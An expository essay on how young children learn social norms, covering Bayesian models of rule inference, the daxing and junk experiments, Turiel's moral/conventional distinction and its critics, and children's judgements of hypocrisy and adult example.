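We can use Bayes' rule to work out how strongly an action should suggest a rule. It combines the child's prior (how probable she thought a rule was beforehand) with how probable the action would be with and without a rule. The numbers that follow are illustrative and were not measured in children.

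Suppose there are four things a person could do with an object, and a child wonders whether a rule requires one of them, pushing it. She gives this a probability of 0.1. If the rule exists, the person will certainly push the object. If it doesn't, the person picks one of the four options at random, so the chance of a push is 1/4. After the child has seen *n* pushes, the probability of a rule is

P(rule | *n* pushes) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1/4)^*n*)

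One push raises the probability of a rule from 0.1 to about 0.31, two raise it to 0.64 and three to 0.88. On these figures, a child who protests after a single push is acting on a rule that she should think probably doesn't exist. For one push to take her to 0.9, she would have to start at about 0.69, which means thinking a rule about pushing was more likely than not before she saw anything.

The example also makes one action look more informative than it was in the junk experiment, because it assumes that the child had pushing in mind from the start. In the experiment, she could at most have wondered whether there was some proper way to handle damaged snail shells, without knowing what it was. If each of the four actions is equally likely to be the proper one, the chance of seeing a push is 1/4 whether or not there is a rule, so the first push leaves the probability of a rule at 0.1. She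 learns from it what the rule would be if there were one, but only the second push starts to suggest that there is one.

The three-year-olds who protested after seeing one action must have got their confidence from somewhere else. They may have a high prior that deliberate actions follow rules. They may also have taken the stranger's manner as evidence of a rule, if people act with more assurance when doing things the usual way.

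An accidental action gives the child no evidence of a rule. If someone's hand slips, the shell is equally likely to move forward whether or not there is a rule, so the child's estimate stays at 0.1. A child who expected rules everywhere might still believe that there was a proper way to handle the shell, but she wouldn't have learned what it was, so she would have nothing to object to when the next person did something different. In the daxing game, the accident cue also gave the children direct evidence that tipping the board was wrong, because the adult treated it as a mistake.

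Repeated pushes by one person are weaker evidence of a rule than the calculation suggests. It treats each push as a separate choice, but someone with a habit of pushing will push every time, whether or not there is a rule. Three pushes by three different people are better evidence, although all three people may just like pushing.

### How far does a rule reach?

Children and adults who accept that there is a rule still have to work out what it covers. "Don't break the vase" might forbid only breaking it, or also standing by while the cat knocks it over. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* that people could learn this distinction between doing harm and allowing it from examples, by ordinary statistical reasoning. Many philosophers and psychologists have instead treated the distinction as the product of emotion or of an innate moral grammar.

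Their argument rests on the "size principle", which psychologists also use to explain how children learn words. When several hypotheses fit the examples, the narrowest makes those examples most probable. Suppose a narrow rule forbids ten ways of causing something, and a broad rule also forbids ten ways of letting it happen. If a violation is picked at random, each way of causing it has a 1 in 10 chance of being picked under the narrow rule and a 1 in 20 chance under the broad one. Each example of someone causing it is therefore twice as probable under the narrow rule, and three such examples multiply the odds in favor of that rule by eight. If the broad rule were in force, the learner should by now have seen a violation in which someone merely let it happen.

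Nichols and colleagues gave adults examples of violations in which a person's action caused some outcome. As the size principle predicts, the participants extended the rule to other actions and outcomes, but not to people who failed to prevent an outcome (blog post *Learning social rules*, 2016).

This explanation does not fully account for how quickly participants inferred the narrow rule. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that one example was enough for them to conclude that a rule covered only actions. In the illustration, one example favours the narrow rule only two to one, so participants must have already expected narrow rules. This expectation could be an innate bias, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn it. Most of the rules people encounter are about actions, so they form an "overhypothesis", a generalisation about what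 rules tend to be like, and apply it to each new rule.

A three-year-old's readiness to see rules everywhere could have a similar origin. If she finds that most things adults do deliberately have a right way to be done, she can reasonably expect the same of the next one. But Ayars and Nichols also tested adults, who have had decades to learn what rules are like, and experiments with adults can't show that three years is long enough.

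A rule may also apply to only one group of people or to everybody. In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols argue that the level of agreement is evidence of which kind of rule it is. They report experiments in which people used how widely others agreed with a moral claim to judge whether it was universally true.

In his book *Rational Rules*, Nichols extends the approach to the belief that whatever a rule doesn't forbid is allowed. This seems at odds with the junk experiment, in which nobody forbade anything and three-year-olds still objected. The difference may come from the evidence learners start with. Someone who hears a list of prohibitions can reasonably suppose that the rest is permitted, but a demonstration only shows what to do.

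### Are the rules of a game norms at all?

Brinck (2014), in *Developing an understanding of social norms and games*, argues that the daxing experiments don't test an understanding of social norms. Her argument uses a distinction from the philosopher John Searle, whose work Rakoczy and colleagues also drew on. A constitutive rule defines what counts as something, such as which move counts as checkmate. It creates an activity but doesn't require anyone to take part or specify how participants should behave.

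Brinck illustrates this with schoolteachers. Someone whose diploma turns out to be forged was never properly a teacher. A qualified teacher who always turns up late is still a teacher, but is blameworthy, and only this person has broken a norm about how teachers should behave. In her view, Max resembles the person with the forged diploma, because when he tips the board he "is not daxing at all". He would break a norm of the game if he daxed with his back to the other players, or in order to hurt them. One child's offer, "I'll show you, this is how you dax!", sounds like an explanation to someone who has misunderstood, and hardly like blame.

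Defenders of the experiments could answer that Max had said he would dax, so the child had reason to complain when he did something else. But the child would then be holding Max to his word, which is a different norm from the rule about the bat. For the daxing game, Brinck's reading is at least as natural as the original one. Rakoczy and colleagues allowed that games may be a special case, because games are more separate from the rest of social life than naming or property. They also left open whether young children who know a game's rules realise that those rules could have been different.

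Brinck's objection has less force against the junk experiment. The stranger there had not named an activity or defined what counted as doing it, so the next person had nothing to misunderstand, yet the children still protested. Three-year-olds also protest outside games, for instance when somebody takes another person's belongings and throws them away. Brinck's argument is a good reason not to rest a theory of norms on daxing alone, but it does not explain these cases. *Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) also questions how much the method can reveal about early normative understanding. A child may also protest without thinking about any kind of rule, and the junk experiment does not exclude that possibility.

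### Do children have a special faculty for norms?

That worry is central to a dispute about where the ability to learn norms comes from. Sripada and Stich hold that people evolved innate mental machinery specifically for norms, and that they learn the norms themselves from their culture. One part of the machinery detects signs that a norm is in force, works out what it requires and stores it. Another part motivates people to comply with the stored norms and to punish those who don't.

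Supporters of this view point out that norms exist in every known society and that children grasp them early. *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways* (Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest evidence on enforcement. The study included 376 children aged five to eight from eight societies, some small-scale and some large. The children learned a sorting game, then watched another child of their own age play it. In all eight societies, they intervened more often when the other child seemed to break the rules than when the child played correctly. How often they intervened varied between societies, as did the words, gestures and actions they used. When they intervened, the other child was more likely to switch to their way of sorting.

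These children were correcting real peers, so the result doesn't depend on how children think of puppets. One of the researchers told Medical Xpress, in *Children will confront their peers, but how they do so varies* (2021), that children from rural small-scale communities protested as much as children from cities, or more. This surprised the researchers, who had expected fewer direct corrections in small communities, where everyone knows everyone and can rely on reputation to keep people in line.

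Kanngiesser and colleagues conclude that enforcing conventional norms seems to be a human universal that appears early. This doesn't make it innate, because, as Heyes argues, societies that face similar problems of cooperation may arrive at similar solutions, and five years is a long time to learn from other people. To show that it is innate, researchers would need evidence that children know more about norms than they could have learned. Heyes thinks children can learn a lot from adults, who constantly reveal what they approve of through their remarks and tone of voice without meaning to teach anything. Reading, for comparison, is important in many societies and has its own mental skills, but it has to be learned because it is too recent for people to have evolved a faculty for it.

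Heyes proposes that young children start with general abilities that many animals share, such as learning from reward and getting used to what is familiar. Explicit thinking about what people ought to do comes later, and children build it through conversation and other contact with people who already have it. She calls the result a "cognitive gadget", a special-purpose way of thinking that people inherit through culture.

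On this account, a three-year-old can protest without any idea of a norm. She has just seen an adult handle an object one way, and she dislikes it when the puppet does something unexpected. Adults have often rewarded her for copying, so she may also feel that she is losing a reward. She has learned that saying "No!" and "must" can make people change what they are doing. Heyes thinks this account is more plausible than the alternative for the junk experiment in particular, because the children had seen one person do the action once, with no sign that anybody else did it or approved of it.

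Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023) agree with much of Heyes's criticism of innate norm machinery but think her alternative goes too far the other way. They favour a middle position, in which children's understanding of norms grows out of their ability to understand intentions and to act jointly with others. Acting on an intention already involves a standard, because the action can succeed or fail. Acting jointly makes that standard public, because each partner can see when the other gets it wrong.

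Their main evidence is that children protest selectively, in ways that a dislike of the unfamiliar doesn't predict. In the second daxing experiment, building with blocks was the most familiar action, and the children had done it themselves a few minutes earlier, but they objected to it only when Max had said he was going to dax. The experiment with 18-month-olds also supports this, because both groups of infants learned the same action, which the adult presented to one group as "ours" and to the other as a preference.

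Simple familiarity can't explain those results, but a more flexible kind of learning might. After several rounds of the game, the word "dax" leads a child to expect certain movements, so building is a surprise even though it is familiar. An adult who talks about what "we" do may be using a tone the child has usually heard when joining in was rewarded. Heyes's account can accommodate most of the selective protest in this way, but only by assuming a different history of rewards for each case. The in-between account explains more of the results with one assumption. But Schmidt and Rakoczy admit that the theories in this field are often too vague to yield competing predictions.

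Heyes suggests an experiment that might show whether children protest because of past rewards or because they understand norms. Before the test, an adult would reward children for doing the opposite of whatever they had just seen. If protest comes from past rewards, the children should now object when the puppet does the same as the adult. If it comes from an understanding of norms, the training should make little difference. But a child who is repeatedly praised for doing the opposite may well conclude that doing the opposite is the rule. She would then protest as Heyes predicts, but because of her understanding of norms, which is the explanation Heyes doubts. A better test might reward children while making it clear that the reward is for a private trick that nobody else has to do. A child who still corrected the puppet would be acting out of habit, while one who left it alone would be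 showing that she can tell a reward from a rule.

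## How do children tell moral rules from conventions?

Three-year-olds protest when a puppet plays a game the wrong way or tears up somebody's drawing. Adults would usually call the game's rule a convention, because people could have agreed to play differently, and the rule against tearing up the drawing a moral one, because breaking it harms someone. Psychologists have studied whether young children see this difference too since the 1970s. Their work mainly bears on whether an action expresses a rule, but they also study what children think the rule depends on.

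### Turiel's disagreement with Piaget and Kohlberg

Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, who described moral development as a series of stages, both thought young children see all rules in much the same way. According to *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both described early morality as obedience to rules that adults make and enforce. Kohlberg believed that from about two and a half to six, children call an act wrong because they know people get punished for it, and that they separate morality from convention only at a much later stage. If that were right, a four-year-old who could get into trouble both for hitting and for wearing pyjamas to school would have no reason to treat the two rules differently.

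Kohlberg thought people separated morality from convention at one of the later stages of moral development. His student Elliot Turiel came to doubt this while studying how people reach that stage. Nucci and Turiel (2009), in *Capturing the Complexity of Moral Development and Education*, recall that the separation did not explain the change between stages, and that children as young as four had already made it. Turiel proposed that morality and convention are distinct domains of thought from early childhood, a position called social domain theory. The moral domain covers welfare, justice and rights. Conventions help people coordinate, vary from place to place, and can be changed by the people who follow them or by their leaders.

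### Hitting and pyjamas

Turiel needed a way to find out which domain a child was using. He took several features that philosophers had proposed as marks of a moral judgement and turned them into interview questions, which became the moral/conventional task. These are the usual answers for two typical acts:

| Question | One child hits another | A child wears pyjamas to school |
|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong? | Yes | Yes |
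| Would it be wrong at a school in another country? | Yes | Not if people there do it |
| Would it be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it? | Yes | No |
| Why is it wrong? | It hurts the other child | It's against the rules, or people don't do that |

Researchers classify a child's judgement as moral if she says the act is wrong, would be wrong elsewhere and would still be wrong if someone permitted it. They analyse her reasons separately.

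Studies from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, including one of preschoolers by Judith Smetana in 1981, overwhelmingly found this pattern. Most children answered differently about the two kinds of act by their fourth birthday. Kelly and Stich, who are critics of Turiel's theory, report in *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality* (2008) that researchers have found the pattern in children as young as three and a half and in people of many nationalities and religions. The wording and order of the questions made no significant difference.

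These results are hard to reconcile with Kohlberg's account, because children get punished for breaking both kinds of rule. A child who thought "wrong" meant "likely to be punished" would say hitting is fine once the teacher allows it.

Children might still be separating serious offences from minor ones, since hitting is usually worse than wearing the wrong clothes. Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker tested this in a study presented in 2002. When they matched moral and conventional transgressions for how serious children thought they were, the children no longer distinguished the two, and tended to call the conventional behaviour more obligatory. If that result is reliable, it is a major problem for the task. But it comes from a single conference paper, and social domain theorists have long said that seriousness isn't one of their criteria.

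### What happens when a child breaks a rule

Turiel thought children build the two domains from different experiences, so he and Larry Nucci went to preschools to see whether they do. *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children* (Nucci and Turiel, 1976) describes 98 transgressions among children aged three to five at four schools. A judge who didn't know the hypothesis classified 48 as moral, such as hurting someone, and 50 as conventional, such as making a mess or skipping rope indoors.

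Another child, nearly always the victim, responded to about four in five of the moral transgressions. Two thirds of these responses were emotional, such as crying or angry commands, and in a third of cases the victim hit back or responded physically in some other way. When adults stepped in, they often explained how the victim had been hurt or encouraged the victim to say so. Only adults responded to all but four of the breaches of convention, mostly by telling the child what to do, and three of the four children who responded were copying an adult.

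Adults reacted about as strongly to moral transgressions as to conventional ones. One teacher told a boy who had drawn on something with a crayon that what he had done was "ridiculous" and that he would be scrubbing it off after school. A child who judged rules by how upset the teacher got would therefore have had trouble telling moral rules from conventions.

The researchers also asked children who had just seen a transgression, in effect, whether it would have been wrong without a rule. In 43 of 46 cases, the child's view matched the judge's classification. Nucci and Turiel (1978) report in *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children* that the figure across all ten schools was 83%. The observations show that children could learn the distinction from victims' reactions, but can't show that they do learn it this way.

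### Knowing a moral rule and keeping it

The task sorts rules by what a child thinks they depend on, and someone can give the usual answer to every question yet still break the rules. The psychologist James Blair gave a version of the task to 20 prisoners charged with murder or manslaughter. The ten who were not psychopaths answered much as other adults do. Similarly, a child who says that hitting is wrong everywhere may still hit someone at playtime.

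The task doesn't test whether children can judge other people's sincerity either. The four-year-old who saw an adult praise sharing and then keep the sweets may tell an interviewer that keeping everything is wrong even if a teacher allows it. The interviewer still wouldn't know whether the child thinks the adult meant what they said.

But the distinction could affect what she concludes from the adult's behaviour. If she thinks the duty to share doesn't depend on anyone's say-so, the adult's selfishness is a reason to doubt the adult but not the rule. A custom such as tapping the lid of the box exists only because people keep it up, so if the adult stops tapping, she has some reason to think the custom has lapsed.

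### Do children hold outsiders to the same rules?

If children think conventions apply only within a group, they should be more tolerant when an outsider breaks one. *Young children enforce social norms selectively depending on the violator's group affiliation* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2012) tested this by recording when three-year-olds protested. The child, an adult and a puppet called Max wore matching bracelets and called themselves "Daxos". A second puppet, Henri, wore a different bracelet, spoke with a French accent and said he was a "Fendi".

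In the game tasks, which resembled daxing, the adult did something arbitrary with some objects, and then a puppet did it differently. In the moral tasks, the adult made something, such as a clay face, and the puppet destroyed it while the adult's back was turned. Each of the 64 children saw one of the puppets break one kind of rule in four tasks. The table shows the average number of tasks in which children protested.

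| | Max (own group) | Henri (other group) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing the game differently | 1.81 | 0.56 |
| Destroying the adult's work | 1.81 | 1.75 |

Children let Henri play the game differently, but objected about as often when he destroyed things as when Max did. They also corrected both puppets equally often for practical mistakes, such as failing to turn the crank of a music box, so they weren't simply afraid of Henri or unwilling to help him. In a follow-up with 32 more children, the outsider had no foreign accent and the adult no longer introduced the game with "We do it like this!" The children still protested more against their own group's puppet, in 2.06 tasks on average compared with 0.75 for the outsider.

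Moral violations also affected whom the children favoured. After Max broke the rules of a game, 14 of 16 children still chose him over Henri to play with a toy dolphin. After he destroyed the adult's work, only 7 of 16 did.

The evidence that children apply moral rules equally to everyone is weaker than it appears from the table. With only 16 children in each group, the study could easily have missed a true difference of about one task in four. The victim was also always the adult from the child's own group, and Schmidt and colleagues leave open whether children would defend an outsider's property. Finally, the game rules were new to the children, who had probably known for some time not to wreck other people's things, so a convention they already knew well would have made a fairer comparison.

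Other research suggests that children sometimes treat outsiders who break moral rules differently from members of their own group. *Children's Third-Party Punishment of Unfairness in Outgroups*, a conference abstract, cites a 2014 study by Jordan, McAuliffe and Warneken in which children punished outsiders more harshly for unfairness. Fairness belongs to the moral domain, so by this measure children enforced a moral rule unequally. Punishment differs from protest, though, because a child may correct someone without wanting them to suffer.

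### Do people moralise acts that harm nobody?

Turiel's theory also predicts that people treat an act as a moral wrong only when they think it involves harm, injustice or a violation of someone's rights. The anthropologist Richard Shweder and colleagues challenged this in 1987 by comparing orthodox Hindus living around a temple in Bhubaneswar, India, with Christians and Jews in Chicago. They asked about acts such as an eldest son getting a haircut and eating chicken the day after his father's death, or a widow eating fish two or three times a week. The Americans saw nothing wrong with either, but the Indians considered both serious offences and, judging by their answers to the follow-up questions, moral ones.

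Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that the Indians did see harm in these acts. They believed that if the son ate chicken, his father's soul would not receive salvation. They also believed that fish would stimulate the widow's sexual appetite, and that if she then had sex, she would offend her husband's spirit. On this reading, both groups thought it wrong to cause suffering but disagreed about the consequences of eating fish.

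This account of the two cases is plausible, but the theory would be hard to refute if researchers could always look for a hidden harm after the fact. People may also believe in the harm because they already condemn the act. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues therefore made up acts that were meant to be offensive but harmless, and asked people directly whether anyone was hurt. In one story, a family eats its dog after a car kills it. In another, a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. People in Recife, a poor city in northern Brazil, were more likely than people in Philadelphia to treat such acts as moral wrongs. Social class mattered much more than location, and poorer people moralised more in every city.

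Unlike Turiel, Haidt asked whether the person should be stopped or punished. Turiel's group rejects this as a test because people punish breaches of convention too. Haidt also left out the question about permission from an authority. Edward Royzman and colleagues later suggested that some people find it hard to imagine a society with different rules. In their experiment, people who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even in a culture where everyone had agreed to allow it. Royzman's group speculated that this might explain the class differences Haidt found, but did not compare richer and poorer people.

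In studies from 2016 and 2020, Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues avoided the main problems with Haidt's questions. They asked participants whether acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag harmed anyone, then used questions close to Turiel's. Participants often gave the moral pattern of answers for acts they had called harmless. Turiel's own group had found something similar in 1991. Many of the American students they interviewed said that incest was wrong in every country, whatever the law, but didn't usually appeal to harm, justice or rights. Turiel's group chose not to call these judgements moral, which keeps the theory's definition of morality but gives up the prediction.

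*Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) describes a study of traditional Arab villages in Israel, where children responded to mixed-sex bathing and calling a teacher by his first name in most of the ways people respond to moral violations. But a religious upbringing doesn't always blur the distinction. *Mistakes to Avoid in Attacking the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Rosas, 2012) recounts interviews in which Nucci and Turiel asked young orthodox Jews and fundamentalist Christians whether God could change the rules. About 90% said it would be wrong even for God to change moral rules, such as the rule against stealing, but not to change rules of religious observance.

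The prediction that people moralise only harm, injustice and violations of rights looks wrong, or at least too narrow. Young children do distinguish hitting from wearing pyjamas, but where they draw the line between moral rules and conventions depends partly on where they grow up.

### Can permission make harm acceptable?

Kelly and colleagues challenged the theory by looking for harmful acts that people do *not* treat as moral wrongs. They noticed that earlier studies had nearly always used schoolyard harms, even when the participants were convicted murderers. In an online survey of 1,635 adults, they added whipping, slavery and the abuse of prisoners and military trainees. In six sets of stories, an authority either prohibited the act or did not. If the wrongness of harm doesn't depend on authority, this should make little difference to people's judgments.

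| Act | Said it was OK when prohibited | Said it was OK when not prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing military trainees | 9% | 58% |
| Hitting at school | 14% | 52% |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 5% | 44% |
| Whipping a drunken sailor | 6% | 22% |
| Abusing prisoners | 1% | 15% |
| Pulling hair at school | 4% | 14% |

The time and place of a story also affected participants' judgments. Many accepted the whipping of a sailor when the story was set 300 years ago, but not when it was set in 2004. Only 11% accepted slavery in ancient Greece and Rome, and 7% accepted it in the American South.

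Rosas thinks flaws in the survey explain most of these results. In four of the nine sets of stories, the victims had done something wrong. People may think an authority can decide whether corporal punishment is right, but not whether harming innocent people is. In six sets, the authority's rules also allowed what morality forbids, so someone who answered that hitting was "OK" might only have meant that it didn't break the school's rules.

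The point about punishment is a good one, but it doesn't apply to hitting at school, where the victim had done nothing and acceptance still rose from 14% to 52%. The point about mixed rules may be mistaken, because the standard task also asks whether an act would be all right if the teacher said there was no rule against it. If that question is ambiguous for adults, it should be ambiguous for children too, yet children in the earlier studies usually said that hitting would still be wrong.

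The survey is strong evidence against the idea that everyone treats every harm as wrong regardless of authority, but weaker evidence against a general tendency to do so. In four of the six sets, most people still rejected the act when it wasn't prohibited, and 86% did for pulling hair. The participants were adults who volunteered online, so the results don't show how a four-year-old would answer.

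Kelly and Stich go further and conclude from this and similar evidence that the mind has no separate moral and conventional domains. They prefer Sripada and Stich's theory, in which people store all norms together and each norm can specify whom it applies to and how serious a violation is. A child could then have a rule about a game that applies only to Daxos and a rule about property that applies to everyone, without sorting them into two kinds. The theory easily accommodates rules that have some features of a moral rule but not others. But it needs a further explanation of why children in so many places learn that hitting is wrong everywhere while wearing pyjamas is wrong only at school.

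### Where does the moral side come from?

Turiel argues that children use what they see to work out which rules are moral. In his example, a child pushes another off a swing and hits him. A child who is watching connects the victim's pain with pain she has felt herself. She compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, prefers the outcome in which nobody gets hurt, and concludes, without having to be told, that people shouldn't hit each other.

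The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a child needs some further belief or ability to get from "this is bad" to "people ought not to do it", and that Turiel doesn't say where it comes from. A child may wish that the victim had not been hurt without thinking that anyone did wrong, just as she might if he had fallen off the swing by himself.

Harm isn't always this easy to see. Nucci and Turiel's 2009 article describes a story in which a bus passenger drops a ten-dollar bill without noticing, and a child could keep it. Eight-year-olds generally said this would be stealing, and so did most 16- and 17-year-olds. But more than half of the 14-year-olds thought the finder had a right to the money. One boy said the money was "in nowhere land". When the person who had dropped it was disabled, nearly everyone would give it back. So children who are sure that hitting is wrong can still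 disagree about whether another act is a moral matter or a personal choice.

Nichols gives emotion a larger role. In his account, children learn both kinds of rule from other people, but rules against things that upset children come to seem independent of authority. He predicted that disgust would have the same effect as distress at someone's suffering, and tested this with a story about a dinner guest who spits in his glass of water before drinking it. As he expected, people tended to say this would be wrong even if the hosts allowed it. American children went further than college students and said it would be wrong elsewhere too.

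Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment with adults and asked whether Bill's behaviour had affected anyone badly. Of their participants, 71% said it had affected the other guests, and those who thought so were more likely to say the hosts' permission didn't make it all right. Two weeks earlier, the researchers had measured how easily participants felt disgust, and those scores didn't predict whether participants would call the act wrong regardless of local rules. This suggests that perceived harm explains Nichols's result better than disgust does. Kelly and colleagues' survey also counts against Nichols's explanation, since 74% of participants accepted ritual cannibalism at funerals in foreign cultures, compared with 56% when the funeral was in northern California. If strong feeling made rules seem universal, the location should have mattered less.

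Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer offer a more general explanation of why some conventions seem unalterable, called the constraint view. They argue that people see conventions as changeable only within limits set by other concerns, such as welfare. A school could replace its uniform with pyjamas, but it couldn't make it all right to send children out into the snow in swimming costumes. Similarly, Bill's hosts can change their table manners, but that won't stop their guests from feeling sick. The constraint view keeps Turiel's distinction while accepting that few rules are purely conventional. To test the view fairly, researchers need to ask people what concerns them about an act, as Royzman and colleagues did, rather than assume a concern whenever a convention seems fixed.

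Teaching must also contribute, because the preschool teachers often explained to children how they had hurt someone. This makes it hard to separate what children work out for themselves from what adults point out. Adults could even be the main source of the distinction, if they justify moral rules by talking about victims and mostly issue commands for conventions.

Children's grasp of moral rules may also be partly innate. Royzman and colleagues suggest that humans have a built-in prohibition on harming others, which makes certain learned rules seem independent of authority. The philosopher Susan Dwyer argues for something like an inborn moral grammar, because the distinction between moral rules and conventions appears so early and so widely. Nucci and Turiel reject this inference and point out that children have many relevant social experiences in their first few years.

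Studies of infants are relevant here because infants have had much less time to learn. The best-known evidence was the hill experiment, published by Kiley Hamlin and colleagues in 2007, in which infants preferred the helper. When Lucca and colleagues planned their large replication, they noted that Hamlin's laboratory and at least one other had repeated the result, but three other groups had failed to. Their replication tested infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months on five continents and found no preference for the helper.

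The replication used video instead of the original live puppet show, which may have made the characters less engaging. But Hamlin had found the effect with video in 2015, so the change of medium alone doesn't convincingly explain the result. The result doesn't rule out an innate contribution to morality, since infants might show a preference in other situations or develop one later. But the hill experiment is no longer good evidence for an innate contribution. Three or four years of seeing other children get hurt and hearing adults talk about it may be enough for children to learn that hitting is different from wearing pyjamas to school.

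## Do children follow what adults say or what adults do?

Children often hear an adult state a rule and then see the same adult break it. A child may notice the mismatch, think less of the adult, or change her own behavior, and she can do one of these without the others. For example, a four-year-old who sees an adult praise sharing and then keep the sweets might dislike the adult for it but still share her own sweets the next day.

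Psychologists have mostly studied what children notice and how they judge it by telling them stories about people who say one thing and do another. These studies provide the most direct evidence on whether children can tell that a speaker doesn't hold the rule they state. To study how children themselves behave, psychologists usually let them win or receive something, then measure how much they give away after watching an adult.

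### Predicting what a speaker will do

In *When Children Treat Condemnation as a Signal*, Hok, Martin and colleagues (2019) ran five experiments with 435 children aged four to nine to study whether children expect people to act on the moral views they express. In the first experiment, one character said "Stealing is bad" and another said "Broccoli is gross" (University of Chicago, *Study finds 7-year-olds start to treat words as a signal*). The researchers asked the children which character was more likely to steal, and which would deserve harsher punishment for stealing.

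Children aged seven to nine thought a character who condemned stealing was less likely to steal than another character, but would deserve harsher punishment if they did. Children aged four to six were less likely to use the condemnation to predict behaviour. The same age difference appeared when the other character praised sharing or said "I never steal". These comparisons help rule out the possibility that older children in the first experiment simply trusted whichever character said something respectable.

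In the final experiment, one character condemned stealing and the other praised it. Both age groups expected the one who praised it to steal. So even the younger children could connect a moral remark with later conduct, at least when the remark was shocking.

Younger children may have ignored the condemnation because nearly everybody says that stealing is bad. Suppose 30% of children steal, and that 80% of those who steal and 90% of those who don't would condemn stealing if asked. These figures are invented, but they show how little a common remark reveals. The probability that a child who condemns stealing is a thief is

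P(thief | condemns) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.28

This is hardly lower than the initial 0.30. If 10% of thieves and 1% of other children would praise stealing, the probability that a child who praises it is a thief is about 0.81. On these figures, a five-year-old who considers only the praise predicts nearly as well as one who considers both remarks.

Condemnation is better evidence if hypocrites are punished for it. When people punish a thief more harshly for having condemned theft, thieves have a reason to keep quiet, so those who condemn it are more likely to be honest. Hok and colleagues note that adults treat condemnation as a costly signal, meaning one that harms the sender if it is false. Children aged seven to nine judged that someone who condemned stealing was less likely to steal and deserved harsher punishment if they did, though they may not have derived one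 judgement from the other.

### Judging a hypocrite

Younger children do think badly of hypocrites when they know both what the person said and what the person did. In *Unmasking Moral Hypocrisy*, Myślińska-Szarek and Baryła (2024) report three studies of children aged four to six. In the first, 133 children judged hypocrites more negatively than people who did wrong without having preached otherwise. The researchers traced this to the inconsistency between words and deeds in two further studies, with 115 and 159 children. They conclude that hypocrites seem less moral and less likeable because they send a false signal about themselves.

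This seems to contradict the finding that children treat condemnation as a signal only from about age seven. The contradiction is partly explained by a difference between the tasks. Predicting who will steal requires a child to infer future conduct from words alone, whereas judging a hypocrite only requires her to compare what someone said with what they then did. She could make that comparison even if she doesn't yet use people's words to predict their behaviour.

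But Hok and colleagues also asked about punishment. That question asked children to suppose that the character who condemned stealing had gone on to steal, so the difficulty was not in predicting what the character would do. Perhaps younger children think equal thefts deserve equal punishments, even if they like the hypocritical thief less. They may also find it harder to judge a theft they have to imagine. Researchers could investigate by asking the same children how much they like the hypocrite and how harshly they would punish that character.

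A mismatch doesn't prove that the speaker was insincere. Someone who believes stealing is wrong may still give in to temptation, and a child who knows only that a person condemned stealing and then stole can't tell whether that person believed it was wrong. Alex Shaw, the senior researcher on the condemnation study, suspects that children may object to people gaining from their hypocrisy rather than to inconsistency itself. Someone who calls broccoli gross and then eats it is also inconsistent, but gets no obvious advantage from the remark.

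Inconsistency may be especially hard for infants, who showed no reliable preference even between characters whose actions were inconsistent. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* points out that infants in other research handled complicated scenes with several characters and took the characters' intentions into account, but each of those characters behaved consistently.

Emilie Bélanger, Victoria Talwar and colleagues told 127 children aged 5 to 12 stories about lying and truthfulness, in which a parent's words and actions either agreed or conflicted. According to McGill University's *Experts* (2026), the children judged inconsistent parents more negatively. When they predicted how another child would act, they relied more on the parent's actions than on the parent's words.

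The researchers measured what the 127 children expected another child to do, not how honest they were themselves. Children could be wrong about what influences other children, so the result doesn't confirm the university's claim that parents' behaviour carries more weight than their words.

### Good deeds done for show

Someone can also keep a rule only to impress other people. In 2014, Gail Heyman and colleagues reported two studies with 119 children aged six to ten. The children heard about characters who gave presents to classmates in need, some in public and some in private. Children aged eight and over rated the private givers more favourably, and were more likely to mention the impression a giver wanted to make. Six- and seven-year-olds showed no sign of suspecting the public givers' motives.

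A few of the younger children mentioned the impression that giving makes, but counted it in the public giver's favour. They explained, for instance, that public givers are nicer because more classmates will know they are nice. These children understood that an audience improves a giver's reputation, but did not see this as a reason to doubt the giver.

Good and Shaw (2022) argue that six- and seven-year-olds don't have a general problem understanding motives. Children this age readily infer that somebody wants to help, and they recognise that a person who claims to be older than they are wants to deceive others. The claim about age is false, but someone who gives a present in public really has given it, so the child has to consider why they gave it. A six-year-old may therefore disapprove of an adult who preaches a rule and breaks it, but fail to suspect one who keeps it only when people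 are watching.

### Preaching and practising

In the late 1960s, psychologists began to test how children behave after an adult preaches one standard and follows another. *Preaching and Practicing* (Rosenhan, Frederick and Burrowes, 1967) used standards of self-reward, which set how well people must do before they may reward themselves. An adult taught each child a strict or lenient standard and followed a strict or lenient one.

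Children kept to the strict standard best when the adult both taught and followed it. If the adult was strict with the child but lenient with himself, the child was especially likely to break strict and lenient rules alike, and to behave ambivalently. Children whose adult was strict with himself but lenient with them broke the lenient standard least.

The hypocrite may have been a bad influence because children doubted that he took the strict standard seriously. But Rosenhan and colleagues suggest another explanation: children may break rules partly because they receive few rewards or see someone else getting more. A child who has to earn each reward while the adult takes them freely may feel cheated.

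Teaching and example both had large effects on whether children adopted the standard, but teaching had the larger effect. This is evidence against the popular view that children ignore what adults say and copy what they do.

Experiments on charity fit the popular view better. In a study James Bryan and Nancy Walbek published in 1970, children met an adult who preached generosity, preached greed or said nothing relevant. The adult then either gave to charity or did not. The children's donations depended on what the adult did, while the preaching made little difference. J. Philippe Rushton also compared words with deeds in a 1975 experiment with 140 children, and found that the adult's example still affected their giving about eight weeks later.

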